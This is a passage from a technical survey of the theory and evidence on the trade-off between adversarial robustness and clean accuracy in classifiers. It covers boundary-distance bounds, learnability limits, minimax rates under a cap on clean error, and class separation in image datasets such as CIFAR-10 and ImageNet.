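| Best robust linear classifier, such as a constant | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Label of the nearest of the three points | 0 | 0 |

Any line that separates the positive point from both negative points must pass within 0.5 of all three. A curved boundary can bend around the positive point, which is about 2 away from each negative point.

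The theorem in the example by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so a more flexible class would not remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy. However, *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) also describes the example as a conflict over linear classifiers.

### How far the robust boundary moves

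Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the boundaries of the r-optimal classifier and the Bayes classifier, with no restriction on the classifier. Within any bounded region, this distance is at most of order √r if the Bayes boundary may have corners and r if it is smooth. They use the Hausdorff distance, which is small only if every point in each classifier's positive region is close to the other's positive region.

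The theorem assumes that inputs occur everywhere, that the densities of positive and negative inputs are continuous, and that their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. It therefore does not cover classes with a gap between them. An earlier bound of order r^(1/(d+2)) was nearly useless when the dimension d was large. Ignoring constants, it gives 0.68 for r = 0.01 and d = 10, while a bound of order √r gives 0.1 and one of order r gives 0.01.

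The square root comes from sharp corners in the Bayes classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a robust classifier rounds off a corner over a length h. This shortens the boundary by order h, so the share of inputs exposed to an attack of radius r falls by order rh. The rounded-off part has an area of order h², and the densities of the two labels differ by order h there, so the clean error rises by order h³. The drop in exposure and the rise in clean error balance when h is of order √r.

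If the boundary is smooth, moving it inwards by h again saves order rh but adds order h² to the clean error, so these terms balance when h is of order r. Morris and colleagues use these calculations, which compare only a few possible shapes, to argue that the two orders are probably the best possible.

The Gaussian example with 20% positive inputs fits the smooth case. The best robust threshold is 0.69/(1 − r), so it rises by about 0.69r when r is small. At r = 0.1, the threshold is 0.77 and the clean error is about 0.0005 above the Bayes error.

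A small distance between the Bayes and robust boundaries limits the increase in clean error, but the robust error can still be large. When the two Gaussian classes are equally common, the two boundaries coincide at every r below 1. The robust error still rises from 0.159 at r = 0 to 0.309 at r = 0.5, because the attacker can push inputs across the shared boundary. Two boundaries can also be far apart and have similar errors, as in the example where η is 0.51 or 0.49. Morris and colleagues write that robust classifiers sacrifice at most order √r in accuracy, but they use "accuracy" to mean the distance between the boundaries, not the share of correct predictions.

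The theorem also concerns one fixed distribution as r shrinks, and its constant depends on that distribution. It therefore does not contradict the worst-case rates of Zhang and colleagues, in which the most harmful distribution changes with r.

Morris and colleagues prove the same bounds for a classifier that minimizes the number of robust errors on a finite sample, when the attacker can move an input only onto other sample points. In d > 2 dimensions, ignoring logarithms and constants, the √r bound requires about r^(−3d/2) training points. The bound of order r requires slightly more than r^(−2d), roughly enough for every ball of radius r² to contain a point. With r = 0.1 and d = 10, these are 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ points. They expect about r^(−d) points, or 10¹⁰ here, to be enough. The finite-sample result also assumes that both labels occur with positive density everywhere, so it covers only data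 with noisy labels.

### A robust classifier that no learner can find

Even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, a sample may not contain enough information to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of distributions. For each distribution in the family, some classifier has 100% astuteness, and one learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. But any learner's astuteness, averaged over the family, is below 51%.

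In the construction, the sign of one feature always equals the label, but an attacker can reverse it. The signs of the other features also determine the label, and the attacker cannot change them. Each distribution in the family uses a different rule to connect those signs to the label. Suppose there are 30 of these other features and the rule can be any function of their signs. There are about a billion sign patterns, so a million training points reveal the labels of at most 0.1% of them. Once the attacker has made the first feature useless, a learner can only guess the label for every other pattern.

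Robust classification can also require more examples than clean classification in less artificial problems. Kumano studies transformers, a type of neural network, that see labelled examples of a new task and then classify another input. In one Gaussian setting, a single example is enough to come within a fixed distance of the lowest clean error, but it takes on the order of √d examples to come equally close to the lowest robust error.

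### The trade-off under a cap on clean error

Zhang and colleagues ask how robust a learner can be if it must also stay accurate. They put a cap b on the expected excess clean error, which the learner must respect for every distribution with a given smoothness β and margin exponent α. They then find the lowest excess robust error that such a learner can guarantee. It is the sum of the same statistical term as in the minimax rate and an attack term that depends on the cap. For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, the attack term is as follows:

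| Cap b | Attack term | Example: r = 0.01, β = 1, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tight: up to r^(β(1+α)) | r^(αβ) | 0.100 for b up to 0.001 |
| Moderate: between the other two | r · b^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) | 0.046 for b = 0.01 |
| Loose: above r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | 0.032 for b above 0.032 |

The cap must be at least a constant times the statistical term, because no learner can guarantee a lower clean error.

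As with the stripes described earlier, a wider bandwidth exposes fewer inputs to attack but adds clean error, so the cap on clean error limits the bandwidth. If the cap is loose, the learner can still use the bandwidth that works best against the attack. A moderate cap forces it to use a smaller bandwidth and follow some narrow stripes that it would do better to ignore under attack.

Tightening an already tight cap does not reduce accuracy further, because even the Bayes classifier exposes at most a share of order r^(αβ) of the inputs to attack.

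Zhang and colleagues give an example with d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2). The best rate for clean error is n^(−1/2). A learner that must attain this rate, up to a constant, can guarantee an excess robust error of order n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−3/8) without that requirement. For a million training points, these rates are 0.010 and 0.0056, ignoring constants. Both go to zero, and their ratio, n^(1/24), grows slowly, reaching 10 only at n = 10²⁴.

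The conflict is larger when r stays fixed. At r = 0.01, the best clean rate with a thousand training points is 0.032, at the edge of the loose range, so the cap doesn't increase the attack term. With a million points, the best clean rate is 0.001, and a learner that attains it has a worst-case attack term of 0.100, about three times the 0.032 possible without the cap.

A shortage of data can hide a conflict between clean accuracy and robustness that exists in the distribution. With few points, the learner must average over a wide area to reduce noise, which also protects against attack. With more points, the learner can improve clean accuracy by following narrower regions, but these are easier to attack.

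Tsipras and colleagues had observed a similar pattern in neural networks. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST's handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the clean accuracy of robust networks fell below that of ordinary ones. The theory covers a different kind of learner, so it is only a possible explanation for these results.

A simulation by Zhang and colleagues, with 3,000 points on a line, shows the three ranges. To the right of 1/4, the positive label is more likely except in two stretches about 0.10 wide, around 0.5 and 0.75. Ignoring these stretches adds about 0.016 and 0.032 to the clean error, respectively. At r = 0.04, following either one puts another 16% of inputs within reach of an attack. As the cap rose from 0.02 to 0.10, the lowest excess robust error among the fitted classifiers was nearly flat, then fell, then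 levelled off. Zhang and colleagues used the true distribution to choose among these classifiers, so no other way of choosing could achieve a lower error.

### Are the classes in image datasets far apart?

Early evidence for a trade-off in images came from comparisons of trained networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted a curve relating their accuracy to the distance an attack needed. On this curve, the distance under the maximum norm falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. However, this pattern among existing models does not rule out others that are both more accurate and more robust.

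Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off is not inherent in such data. They scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and measured the smallest distance, under the maximum norm, between images with different labels.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
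|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

A few duplicate or very noisy images were exceptions. On the house numbers, for instance, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257 images. All the distances in the table are more than twice the usual attack radius. If the underlying classes are also that far apart, a classifier that labels each point with the nearest class has zero clean error and zero robust error.

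Yang and colleagues therefore blamed the training methods for the observed loss of accuracy. Three robust methods, including adversarial training and TRADES, did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training. It also raised both their clean and robust accuracy on test images, so at least part of the loss was avoidable.

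The measurements are weaker evidence, because we cannot infer from the distances between sampled images that the classes are separated. Suppose that images with 3,072 values each, as in CIFAR-10, were random noise labeled by coin toss. The chance that two such images differ by at most 0.2 in every value is 0.36³⁰⁷², or about 10^(−1363). Any realistic sample would therefore appear well separated, although no classifier could do better than guessing. Real labels are far from random, but a new image could still lie close to the other class without being close to any training image of that class.

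Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They expect images close to another class to be too rare to matter on the test sets. Dobriban and colleagues add that the assumption that classes are separated does not fit overlapping distributions such as Gaussian mixtures, and that cutting off the overlapping parts would cause a large test error.

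A more basic objection is that a classifier can exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* makes this point about images. Human vision suggests that accurate and robust classifiers exist, and ordinary networks learn to be accurate, but a learner may still be unable to achieve both accuracy and robustness from the available data.

Robustness still reduces accuracy in recent experiments. Kumano trained transformers on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes absent from training. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

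| Dataset | Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4 | 27.6 |
| | Adversarial | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0 | 23.8 |
| | Adversarial | 74.6 | 62.4 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points on Tiny ImageNet. The loss of 3.4 points on Caltech-256 could be due to chance, because accuracy varied by almost 4 points between runs. On both datasets, accuracy under attack rose by much more than clean accuracy fell. Kumano also proves that the trade-off remains with unlimited data when the tasks are Gaussian mixtures, but this is weak evidence about images, whose classes may overlap much less.

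The usual definition of robust error can also exaggerate the conflict, because it judges predictions against the original label even if the attack has changed the correct label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) counts only attacks that leave the true probability of each label unchanged. For a linear classifier and a linear true rule, under the Euclidean norm and without label noise, this stricter error at attack radius r equals the usual robust error at r·sin θ, where θ is the angle between the learned and true boundaries. At an angle of 10 degrees, the stricter error at r = 0.5 equals the usual robust error at r = 0.087. If the boundaries coincide, the stricter error is zero at every radius, while the usual robust error still includes every input within r of the boundary.
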